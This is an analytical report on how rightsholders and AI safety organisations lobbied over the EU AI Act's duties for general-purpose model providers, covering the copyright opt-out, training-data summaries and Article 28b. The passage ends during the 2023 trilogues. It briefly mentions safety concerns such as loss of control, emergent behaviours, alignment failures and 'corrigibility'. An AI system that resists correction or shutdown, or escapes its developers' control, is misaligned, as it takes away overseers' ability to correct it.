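# How copyright interests and safety advocates shaped the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

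## The law, the three groups and what each wanted

The Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, with stricter rules for riskier uses. One chapter instead regulates the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider".

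One chapter of the Act gives providers two sets of duties. Article 53 requires nearly all of them to document their models, publish a summary of the content they trained on, and keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting a publisher's decision to opt out of training. Article 55 adds duties for the makers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as carrying "systemic risk". These companies must also test their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

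Authors, performers, publishers, producers and the societies that collect royalties for them advocated the copyright duties. The advocates of the risk duties were mostly small nonprofits worried about severe harm from highly capable AI. The pairing is odd because the two sides had different members and expertise, and neither set of duties logically depends on the other. Readers need to know a little about how the EU makes law to see how both sets ended up in one chapter and whether one side's success helped or hurt the other.

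### How the EU makes a law, and what a code adds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, can each amend a proposal, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

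Most of the hard bargaining happens in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, counts 973 between 2019 and 2024. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill, leads Parliament's team, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the national governments. The negotiators share a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for any compromise wording. Officials deal with technical points in separate meetings, and there are further bilateral contacts between the two levels.

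Parliament's negotiators must report back to their committee, but Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what they discussed. In a case that Del Monte cites, the EU's judges found that this reporting duty did not make up for the secrecy of the talks, because there were no detailed and uniform minutes. The secrecy is a serious handicap for this report, because much of the chapter on general-purpose models took shape in trilogue. The provisions for a code of practice, for example, appear in neither Parliament's nor the Council's text from before the talks.

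The Act is a regulation, which, as the European Commission explains in *Types of EU law*, binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that governments must achieve through their own national laws. The EU's copyright rule on automated copying is in a 2019 directive, so it applies through 27 national laws, while the Act's duties on AI providers are the same across the EU.

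The Act states its duties in general terms, and Article 56 provides for a voluntary code of practice that fills in the detail. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, ran the process that produced the first code in July 2025. A company that signs can point to its adherence to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, though this is not conclusive and the Commission may still examine the individual case. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information, and it may count a signatory's commitments in the signatory's favour when it sets a fine.

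Calling the Code "voluntary" is slightly misleading. The regulator would measure most of the large providers against it, so it was worth lobbying over line by line. But its drafters also needed companies to sign it, which gave providers a kind of leverage that no other group had. The template for the summary of training content was formally free of that pressure, because the Commission wrote it separately and every provider must fill it in, whether or not they sign the Code.

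### The opt-out, and why it depends on disclosure

Training a model involves copying very large amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright, and copying normally requires permission. The 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. According to the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, one exception covers scientific research and the other covers any purpose, but rightsholders can opt out only from the second.

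The second exception, Article 4, is the one that matters for commercial AI. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. Under the third paragraph, which IPPT's *Article 4* reproduces, this permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

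The owner of a news site who doesn't want its articles used for AI training can add an instruction to robots.txt, a small text file that tells crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) what they may visit. If an AI company's crawler finds no reservation of rights there or anywhere else, the company may copy the articles without asking or paying. If it finds one, the exception no longer applies and the company needs the owner's authorisation, as *Recital 105* in the Act's preamble confirms. The owner can refuse or name a price.

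Copyright holders who say nothing are treated as giving permission, and whether an objection counts depends largely on whether machines can read it. Courts are still working out what "machine-readable" requires. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that automated systems must be able to find, interpret and apply the reservation reliably, in a case that later went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under that test, a sentence of ordinary prose in a site's terms of use might not be enough.

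It was also unclear whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining at all, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule. In November 2026 one of its Advocates General, who advise the judges before they decide, concluded that the exception does generally cover training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes some of these views as provisional, and they do not bind the Court. If the judges agree, the opt-out will be a European publisher's main protection against free use of its work for training.

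If the company ignores the notice, the owner of the news site may see from its server records that a crawler visited, but not what happened to the copies. The company may also have obtained the same articles from a republishing site or a ready-made dataset that has no record of the original reservation. The finished model contains no list of its sources, so an owner who suspects a breach has very little evidence to take to court.

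In a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on the Advocate General's Opinion, reports the advice that the judges should decline to answer the questions about training, in part because there was no evidence that Google had used those articles. Evidence alone would not have changed that advice, since in the Advocate General's view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers. Still, the lack of evidence was the first obstacle, and a publisher can hardly overcome it without information that only the provider has.

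The Act's response is the training-content summary. *Recital 107* says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights, for example by listing the main datasets, while being "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A publisher may learn from such a list where to look, but not whether the datasets include its own pages.

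The AI Act offered rightsholders a second advantage. Copyright is territorial, so a provider that trains its model in California can argue that European law does not govern the copying. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, reads the Act as requiring any company that places a model on the EU market to respect opt-outs, wherever the mining took place. This helps explain why rightsholders, who could already sue under copyright law, put so much effort into a bill about AI safety.

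### Four sets of interests

Rightsholders wanted disclosure, consent and payment. Disclosure came first in practice, since the other two are hard to enforce without it. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes a long campaign by rightsholders to learn where their works had entered training datasets, as developers grew more reluctant to tell them. Payment is worth more to rightsholders than disclosure. The news outlet PYMNTS, covering the wider opt-out debate, reports that rights owners regard reliable control over access as essential to a market for training data, and that technology companies would rather no such market developed. Rightsholders also had a reason to want duties on every model maker, because a small model trained on a novel used without permission harms the novelist as much as a large one does.

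Safety organisations wanted evaluation, risk mitigation and public oversight of the few most capable models. The groups that recur in this history are the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain. The harms that concerned them resemble the first ones listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which are major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. These harms depend on what a model can do, so the groups had little reason to oppose lighter rules for weaker models. They did care about how general-purpose AI was defined. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite a Future of Life Institute paper which recommended that the category include both foundation models and generative AI. This definition would still allow heavy duties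 for only a few companies, and would mainly prevent developers from escaping the rules by labelling their models differently.

Providers wanted low costs, secrecy about their data and legal certainty. *Copyright compliance and confidentiality finding common ground in generative AI* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) reports their fear that the training summary would be expensive and would expose trade secrets. They also had a legal motive for secrecy, which few would admit publicly, because a detailed public list of sources would show who might sue them. But a company that wants legal certainty and faces vague statutory duties and large fines may prefer a detailed code, even a fairly demanding one, to waiting for a regulator's interpretation. Some other businesses had different interests from the model makers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies duties on providers partly by the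 needs of downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models and cannot meet their own obligations without information about them.

A fourth group was the fundamental-rights organisations, including Access Now, Article 19 and EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. Their first complaint was about the original bill's general approach, not frontier models. Gstrein and colleagues describe criticism from civil society, including EDRi, that the bill treated AI as a matter of product safety and neglected harm to people's rights. These organisations could agree with the safety groups on the need for binding duties and independent scrutiny, but could easily oppose them on what the duties should cover. Article 55 also serves the rights organisations if "systemic risk" includes discrimination and threats to privacy, but if the term means weapons and loss of control over AI,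 the article largely leaves out their concerns and draws regulators' attention elsewhere.

The three groups outside industry all had reason to place duties on the company that makes the model, and not only on the firms that use it, because the training data and the dangerous capabilities both come from that company. All three also needed the company to keep records, and none was willing to take its word for what the records contained.

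The groups agree less about who should see those records. Margoni and King (2026) find that Article 53 tends to send sensitive information to narrow audiences in confidence and information for public accountability to everyone. Rightsholders count as part of the public in this scheme, so disclosure to the AI Office alone does not help a novelist who wants to sue. A safety organisation can accept considerable confidentiality if a competent regulator or an outside evaluator sees the material. It may even prefer confidentiality, since publishing a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon is dangerous. Others wanted publication for reasons unconnected with copyright. Open Future argues in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* that the summary should also serve people concerned with cultural and linguistic diversity, fair competition and consumer rights.

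A provider could fight having to publish its data sources and accept confidential safety reports, or do the reverse, depending on which would hurt it more. One group might therefore have gained at another's expense, even if the two never opposed each other.

### Alliance, parallel pressure and trade-off

In this report, an alliance means documented cooperation between copyright and safety organisations. A joint statement signed by both kinds of organisation would establish one, as would a draft amendment they wrote together or records of a coordinated approach to negotiators. Alliances vary in depth. Signing a letter takes little effort, and a letter with fifty signatories on one narrow demand is poor evidence of a common strategy.

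Parallel pressure means that groups pushed for the same result without documented cooperation. Separate position papers that make the same demand are enough to show it. The finding is always provisional, because private contacts leave few traces and a leaked email could later reveal that the groups had cooperated. But similar timing alone does not prove that they were in contact. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which gave publishers, safety researchers and legislators each a reason to act within the same few months.

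A trade-off is a concession to one interest that sets back another, whether or not anyone bargained for it. Successive drafts can show that copyright duties grew while safety duties shrank, or the reverse, but that is only a correlation unless something connects the two changes, such as a limit on how many obligations providers would accept before they refused to sign. Showing an actual bargain requires further evidence, either a participant's account or a negotiating document that presents the two points as one package. Such evidence is scarce for the trilogues, for the reasons the judges gave, and for the Code, because the independent experts who drafted it signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030.

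## How general-purpose models entered the bill, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's April 2021 bill contained no duties for the makers of general-purpose models and nothing on copyright in training data. By June 2023 Parliament had voted to add provisions on both, in a single article. Safety organisations had campaigned for duties on model makers for about a year before the copyright provision appeared in any known draft.

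### A bill about uses

The Commission modelled its bill on product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, traces the bill's conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the rules) to that law. A maker of toys or lifts knows what the product is for, and the Commission assumed much the same about AI. A company's duties depended largely on its system's intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk, so the company selling it had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

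GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, had no specific intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick use it in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023) to show that the Commission's proposal was already out of date when it appeared. The Commission had kept the approach of its February 2020 White Paper, which judged risk by sector and intended use. A firm that turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool would therefore have had the full duties of a high-risk provider, while OpenAI would have had few or none. The Mozilla Foundation later said the draft effectively exempted developers from several of the law's requirements.

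National governments were the first to try to fill the gap. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the Council's working text. France took over in 2022 and proposed actual requirements. According to DataEthics, these were lighter than the rules for high-risk systems and relied on "internal control", meaning companies would check their own compliance.

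### The Future of Life Institute's amendments

Safety organisations joined the debate early and brought legal text, though they did not put general-purpose AI on the agenda. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 by the MIT academic Max Tegmark to reduce risks of human extinction, and its funders include Elon Musk. It opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. NEWS.am, summarising a report by Politico, credits the institute's three-person team with influencing some of the bill's most disputed parts. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, found the team pragmatic and legally competent, if sometimes too worried about technology.

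In May 2022 the team set out its amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It defined a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or translating, with multiple intended and unintended purposes. Three new articles would follow:

- Article 4a would make providers meet the bill's standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, inform users about safety and register their systems in an EU database.
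- Article 4b would require a conformity assessment before release, with the involvement of a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products.
- Article 4c would let several companies count as providers of the same system, so that a firm adapting a model would take on duties without releasing the original developer.

The Institute's argument was mostly economic. If the law ignored developers, the small European firms that built on their models would have to make those models compliant, which they might be technically unable to do. Much of this argument came from ALLAI, an organisation concerned with responsible AI. The Institute also argued that one flaw in a widely used model could reappear in hundreds of applications, and that the developer was best placed to foresee misuse. Its examples were anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data, extremist propaganda and a chatbot that told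 someone to commit suicide. The paper does not mention extinction or loss of control, although the Institute exists to address these risks.

This was probably a sensible tactic. The bill protected health, safety and fundamental rights, and many people in Brussels worried about American firms passing costs to European ones. According to the paper, Voss suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Voss had also been Parliament's rapporteur for the 2019 copyright directive, so at least one legislator had an interest in both halves of the later article. This does not show that the two lobbies cooperated through his office.

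### What the developers wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) draws on documents that show large technology companies trying to keep general-purpose systems out of the bill. At a Google-funded summit in April 2022, Google vice president Marian Croak argued that such systems should not have to comply with the high-risk rules. Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. Ten European software associations made the same request in a public letter that September, summarised in Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). They objected that the French proposal would burden open-source developers at every stage of their work, including those who put nothing on the market.

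*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, in which it wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways.

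In the white paper, OpenAI asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have made generative systems high-risk if their output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It argued that labelling AI content would be enough. It also asked to be allowed to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment, and for exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

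The disagreement between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute was fairly narrow, since both accepted that a model could cause harm in some uses and not in others. OpenAI concluded that the law should apply where someone chooses a risky use. The Institute replied that the firm choosing the use often can't inspect or repair the model, so a rule that binds only that firm would make it responsible for many faults it can't fix. This argument seems right for faults that come with the model, such as bias or poor security. It is less persuasive when a hiring manager relies too heavily on a chatbot's ranking, though the Institute did not propose to free downstream firms of responsibility for such mistakes.

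### The letter of October 2022

On 25 October 2022, ten organisations wrote to members of Parliament in a letter published as the Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Two of them, the Institute and The Future Society, were safety organisations. The others included the rights organisations Access Now, EDRi, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Bits of Freedom and Panoptykon.

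The letter called for providers of general-purpose systems to meet all the bill's requirements for high-risk systems, however they distributed their products. Downstream users would keep duties that depended on the particular use, such as human oversight. The letter was stricter than the Institute's own paper in one respect, since the paper had demanded most of those requirements only "to the fullest extent possible", but it dropped the paper's demand for a compulsory outside assessment.

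The Institute published the letter and probably supplied much of the text. The letter lists the same four harms as the May paper, and both documents contain nearly the same sentence about one system serving as the foundation for several hundred others. But the rights organisations that signed it already worked on bias, manipulation and privacy, so they did not have to adopt another group's agenda.

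Five weeks before ChatGPT was released, the safety groups and the fundamental-rights organisations formed a full alliance, with a joint letter that made a specific legislative demand. No rightsholder signed the letter, and it does not mention copyright.

### The Council's position and ChatGPT

The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that other firms might use in high-risk products. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that the Council left the hard questions about regulating these models for the Commission to settle later. The position gave safety organisations little beyond the principle that general-purpose systems should be regulated, and it included nothing for rightsholders.

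The Council's definition, as quoted in Fortune (2023), covered systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", where the Institute had written "able to". The Council's wording gave some weight to what a company claimed it had built, not just to what the system could do. Critics also found the Council's definition too vague, and thought the duties exposed open-source projects to too much legal liability.

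OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, days before the Council settled its text. The Council had been drafting rules on general-purpose systems since 2021, so Boine and Rolnick can't be quite right to date lawmakers' recognition of the gap to ChatGPT's release. But the release did make the subject urgent in Parliament, which had not yet fixed its position. On 14 March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, presented their own proposal on general-purpose AI. A draft of 16 March already had an Article 28b with duties on safety, fundamental rights and data governance.

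ChatGPT also brought in people who had paid little attention to the bill. Illustrators had been alarmed since image generators such as Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, but the associations of authors and performers later wrote that the need to protect human creativity "only became apparent over the last months". Safety researchers also became more vocal. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and Musk was among its supporters.

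More than 50 institutions and individuals signed a policy brief on general-purpose AI dated 13 April 2023. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, led it with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and colleagues from Mozilla, Yale and elsewhere. They argued that general-purpose AI carries risks that nobody can fully control at the point of use, and that developers must answer for their data and design choices and should not be able to shift responsibility to customers with a standard legal disclaimer. They also recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI, because they expected a law about chatbots to be out of date soon.

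The signatories were wary of tests, however, because methods for evaluating models were still in dispute. They feared that a law endorsing a narrow set of methods would produce a "superficial checkbox exercise". Safety organisations had reason to take this seriously, since evaluation was one of their highest priorities. West told Tech Policy Press, for *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussions on the brief had begun before ChatGPT. The brief repeated the main demand of the October letter, but the published accounts give no sign that the two efforts were coordinated.

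### The authors' call of 19 April 2023

Six days later the copyright side published its most ambitious safety argument, the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), in which 43 guilds and unions asked the EU institutions for rules on generative AI. Most of the contributions came from German associations of writers, actors, composers, photographers, journalists and translators. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer and partner at the firm Hausfeld, was one of the paper's three named authors.

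The associations discussed risks to society before copyright. They wrote that they shared AI experts' concern about "a loss of control over such systems". They reproduced the list of twelve risks from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which includes weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". They then asked that providers of foundation models (the usual term for general-purpose models in 2023) meet certain conditions before entering the European market.

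The conditions would require providers to disclose their training material in full, prove a legal basis for using it, and accept liability for everything their systems generate. An adequate share of the material would have to come from European and professional sources, and part of the computing would have to take place in Europe. Companies that run search engines or social media could not also provide foundation models. These conditions have little to do with weapons or emergent behaviour, and none is a test for dangerous capabilities.

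The associations focused mainly on three risks from OpenAI's list, namely falsehoods, users' excessive trust in them, and disinformation. Professional writing and reporting can be offered as a way to help address all three. If bad data makes a model unsafe, then reliable, edited and presumably licensed data makes it safer, and a commercial demand becomes a safety measure. Separating models from search engines is likewise a familiar remedy in competition law. This part of the call reads as if the associations picked the risks to fit the remedies.

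The associations appealed to fundamental rights because the AI Act was a law on safety and fundamental rights, and its drafters could have dismissed copyright as outside its scope. They pointed out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. Since the March draft required general-purpose systems to respect fundamental rights, they argued, it should require respect for copyright as well.

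The broader fears may still have been sincere. The second half of the document reproduces statements that the member associations had issued on their own. The German screenwriters' guild took the call by hundreds of scientists and entrepreneurs for a moratorium as evidence that society needed more time to understand AI. The board-game authors put ethical and social problems first and copyright second. Others were calmer. The musicians opposed a ban on AI, and the translators compared machine translation to a mathematician's calculator. The associations also had a stake in public trust, since photographers, for example, are worse off when people don't believe photographs.

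Both explanations are therefore partly true. The associations' belief about disinformation seems genuine and specific, but they borrowed a public argument about loss of control and weapons and gave it only a few lines.

The associations agreed most closely with the safety organisations on who should count as a provider. Under the draft, the original developer of a high-risk system stopped being its provider once another firm had substantially modified it. The associations wanted foundation-model developers to remain "(co-) providers", as the Institute's Article 4c had proposed a year earlier, but they cited legal scholarship and competition arguments rather than the Institute. The call lists no safety organisation as an author or contributor. It is strong evidence that the two groups were pressing lawmakers in parallel and that rightsholders found safety arguments useful, but it does not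 show that they were allied.

### Who proposed the copyright clause

The clause Parliament adopted seems to have originated within days of the call, or perhaps before it. Reuters reported on 28 April that negotiators had drawn it up within the previous two weeks (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023, *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*). Its source, who was familiar with the talks, also said that some committee members had first proposed a complete ban on using copyrighted material for training, but gave this up in favour of disclosure.

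According to another Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, Tudorache and Benifei proposed last-minute changes to the bill on 17 April. Because the dates fit, the two rapporteurs are the most likely sponsors of the disclosure clause. If so, they acted two days before the associations published their call, so its publication cannot have prompted the proposal. The associations may well have spoken to MEPs earlier, though, since they knew the March draft in detail.

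The same day, a dozen MEPs working on the bill, including Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023), released an open letter on "very powerful" AI. They agreed with parts of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, asked world leaders to hold a summit, and urged laboratories to keep control of the systems they were building. So the politicians in charge of the bill took up frontier risk and probably training disclosure on a single day. This shows how crowded their agenda was, but not that the people lobbying them on each subject had met.

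The Commission was not pushing for the clause. According to the law firm Freshfields, its position was to keep monitoring AI's effects on the creative sectors and its interplay with the law. Support for disclosure also came from people who disagreed with authors about much else. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal analysis published before the committee vote, quotes Communia, an association that defends the public domain, calling for a "robust general transparency requirement". Communia thought the existing opt-out was a fair balance and wanted it to work, while the authors' associations thought it was nearly useless. Both could support disclosure, which may be why it survived when the training ban did not.

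The same analysis found the first wording unworkable. Providers would have had to publish "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". They could not have listed the protected material in their data, because nobody keeps a register of copyrighted works, ownership differs from country to country, and even quite trivial texts can qualify for protection. Because of the haste, no one had assessed the clause's impact either. By the committee vote on 11 May, according to Inside Privacy, the drafters had changed "summary" to "sufficiently detailed summary", which raised the standard but did not address the objection.

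### Article 28b

The two lead committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Wodecki (2023), in *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. The text defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The adopted amendments of the European Parliament gave its provider these duties:

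| Paragraph of Article 28b | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Comply before release, in whatever form the model reached users, including open source |
| 2(a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document what remained |
| 2(b) | Use only datasets under appropriate governance, with checks on their sources and biases |
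| 2(c) | Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, with extensive testing |
| 2(d) | Reduce energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable |
| 2(e) | Write documentation and instructions for downstream providers |
| 2(f) | Set up a quality management system |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database |
| 3 | Keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years |
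| 4, for generative AI only | (a) Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI; (b) build in safeguards against illegal output; (c) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of copyrighted training data |

Much of paragraph 2 resembles what the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2022, including the assessment of foreseeable risks, information for downstream firms and registration. The paragraph also uses "corrigibility", an unusual word in product law. The term comes from AI safety research and means that a system allows people to correct it or switch it off. Someone familiar with that research probably helped with the drafting, though the amendments don't show who.

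The Institute wanted the involvement of a notified body to be compulsory, but Parliament only mentioned involving independent experts as one suitable method for assessing risks and evaluating models. Parliament also rejected shared provider status, which the Institute and the authors' associations had both sought. Once another firm had substantially modified a particular high-risk system, the original developer would cease to be its provider and would owe that firm documentation and assistance. Article 28b partly made up for this, because the developer still had direct duties for the model itself.

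Rightsholders got much less than they had demanded. The data-governance duty in paragraph 2(b) covered suitability and bias but not proof of a legal basis for the data, which the associations had requested. Paragraph 4(c) applied "without prejudice" to copyright law, so it did not settle when training needed permission or create a right to payment.

Parliament's June 2023 text imposed the risk duties on every foundation model and the copyright duty only on generative ones. The final Act nearly reverses this. Parliament's risk duties were so broad that they were easy to attack, and France, Germany and Italy did so in a joint paper that autumn. In June, however, neither set of duties had visibly grown at the other's expense. The risk duties were in the draft by mid-March, and Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that MEPs confirmed their earlier plans for foundation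 models when they added late provisions on generative AI.

Part of the result suited OpenAI. Parliament did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it created a separate category for foundation models, which the company told TIME it had supported. Parliament also dropped the amendment on content that falsely appears human, as OpenAI had requested. The authors' associations, by contrast, had welcomed similar wording in the March draft and asked to extend it from text to images and video. In place of the amendment, Parliament relied on telling people when they were dealing with an AI, much as the white paper had recommended. Daniel Leufer of Access Now judged that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions also "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

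Sarah Chander of EDRi, who reviewed the white paper for TIME, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That is fair for the high-risk label, but the documents don't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused the result. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, and some MEPs may have preferred a separate regime on its merits. OpenAI's models would still have had to satisfy all of Article 28b, including a disclosure duty that did not exist when the company wrote to the Commission. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the threat.

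## The campaigns during the trilogues, June to December 2023

Anyone could read and comment on Article 28b of Parliament's AI Act text, but outsiders depended on leaks and private contacts to follow the compromise wording negotiated in the trilogues. Safety organisations and rightsholders both supported the article and wanted it to be stricter. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace it with codes of conduct, which gave the two groups common opponents.

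### What the safety side wanted

*AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out the Future of Life Institute's position in July. Brakel and Uuk wanted Article 28b to cover every general-purpose system, and proposed a duty to "know your customer", a common practice in finance. A provider would have to find out what each business customer planned to do with its model, check regularly that the customer was doing that, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. They noted that Microsoft had proposed a version of this duty and that OpenAI also favoured it.

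They also revived a demand that the joint letter of October 2022 had left out, that an outside body take part in assessing these systems. They asked the EU to create a new agency to coordinate enforcement and to close a loophole that would let companies avoid their duties by declaring that their systems were not for high-risk uses. The institute was more open about its fears than in 2022. Brakel and Uuk wrote about chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and about "technical alignment failures", in which a model causes harm because it does not behave as its developers intended.

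The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) is more ambitious. The institute is an independent research body whose work covers more than severe harm. It wanted developers to notify regulators when they began a large training run, and to disclose how much computing power they used and what the model could do. It compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States and argued that developers should carry a similar burden of proof. It also wanted an accredited outsider to assess each model before release and vetted researchers to be able to test it afterwards, with no exemption for open-source models.

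Neither organisation made a recommendation on copyright. Read literally, their proposals would still have helped rightsholders, because the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Article 28b "implemented in full" and the Future of Life Institute wanted to extend the article's obligations to all general-purpose systems. But both based their arguments on safety, fundamental rights and the position of small firms, and their proposals seem to have covered copyright only because it was in the same article.

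### What rightsholders wanted

GESAC, which represents European authors' societies, and eleven other associations of publishers, record companies, film producers and picture agencies called Parliament's clause a first step. In GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, they asked for detailed records of every protected work a company had used and the basis on which it had obtained each one. The records would go back to the start of development, cover training done outside Europe and be open to rightsholders. If a company failed to keep them, the law would presume that it had used the works in question. A publisher with no evidence of copying could then have relied in court on the gap in the company's records.

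Organisations of journalists and of newspaper and magazine publishers thought the summary requirement Parliament wanted was justified but unworkable, as legal analysts had said in the spring. They proposed instead that AI systems automatically record all content fed into them, so that a publisher could check for its own articles. They made the proposal in *Putting an end to AI black boxes, unmitigated harms and unfair exploitation*, a letter to the negotiators that is on the website of the German association BVPA, and argued that it was technically feasible and would not be a disproportionate burden.

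They also wrote that such records would help protect democratic debate from disinformation and bias. The authors' call of April 2023 had made a similar argument alongside warnings about weapons and loss of control, which the press organisations left out. Their narrower argument is more convincing, because a record of sources could help someone work out why a model repeats a falsehood.

French rightsholders had a particular problem with their own government. In October, 70 professional organisations wrote to Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, in a letter translated in CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). They said foundation models were a kind of "black box" to authors, asked for a detailed list of works and their sources, and urged France to defend Article 28b(4) instead of rallying other governments against it. France had traditionally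 supported the creative industries in Brussels, but it also wanted its own AI industry. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the new French committee on AI included a founder of the start-up Mistral and representatives of Google and Meta.

On 23 November, European organisations of writers, translators, composers, journalists and other creative workers made their own appeal. Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* puts their number at about fifteen. In CIAM's *Europe's creative community urges EU policymakers to put transparency back*, they asked that companies prove they had trained their AI lawfully and label all artificial content.

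The creative workers and the press organisations disagreed about the opt-out in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The press organisations accepted the opt-out and wanted records so that they could enforce it. The creative workers asked lawmakers not to mention Article 4 in the AI Act, because it had "yet to prove" its legitimacy and effectiveness for AI. Their concern makes sense, since a law that requires companies to respect opt-outs also suggests that they may train on everything else.

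Other civil society groups supported transparency but opposed much of what rightsholders wanted to use it for. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), which other public-interest organisations signed, repeats Communia's earlier defence of the text and data mining exceptions. The signatories wanted more openness about all training data, whether or not it was protected by copyright. They thought that making developers list every item was impractical, and unnecessary for checking opt-outs. They also wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial projects and open-source models, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted no open-source exemption for foundation models, so civil society groups were divided on safety as well as copyright.

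### Spain's tiers and the companies' objections

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed in October to divide the models into tiers. The proposal, described in a statement on the website of Hub France IA (2024), would give all foundation models transparency duties. It would add further duties for "very capable" foundation models, identified by computing power, and for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the negotiators were considering regular checks by independent auditors for the very capable models. Makers of foundation models would also have to show how they followed EU copyright law and let rightsholders opt out.

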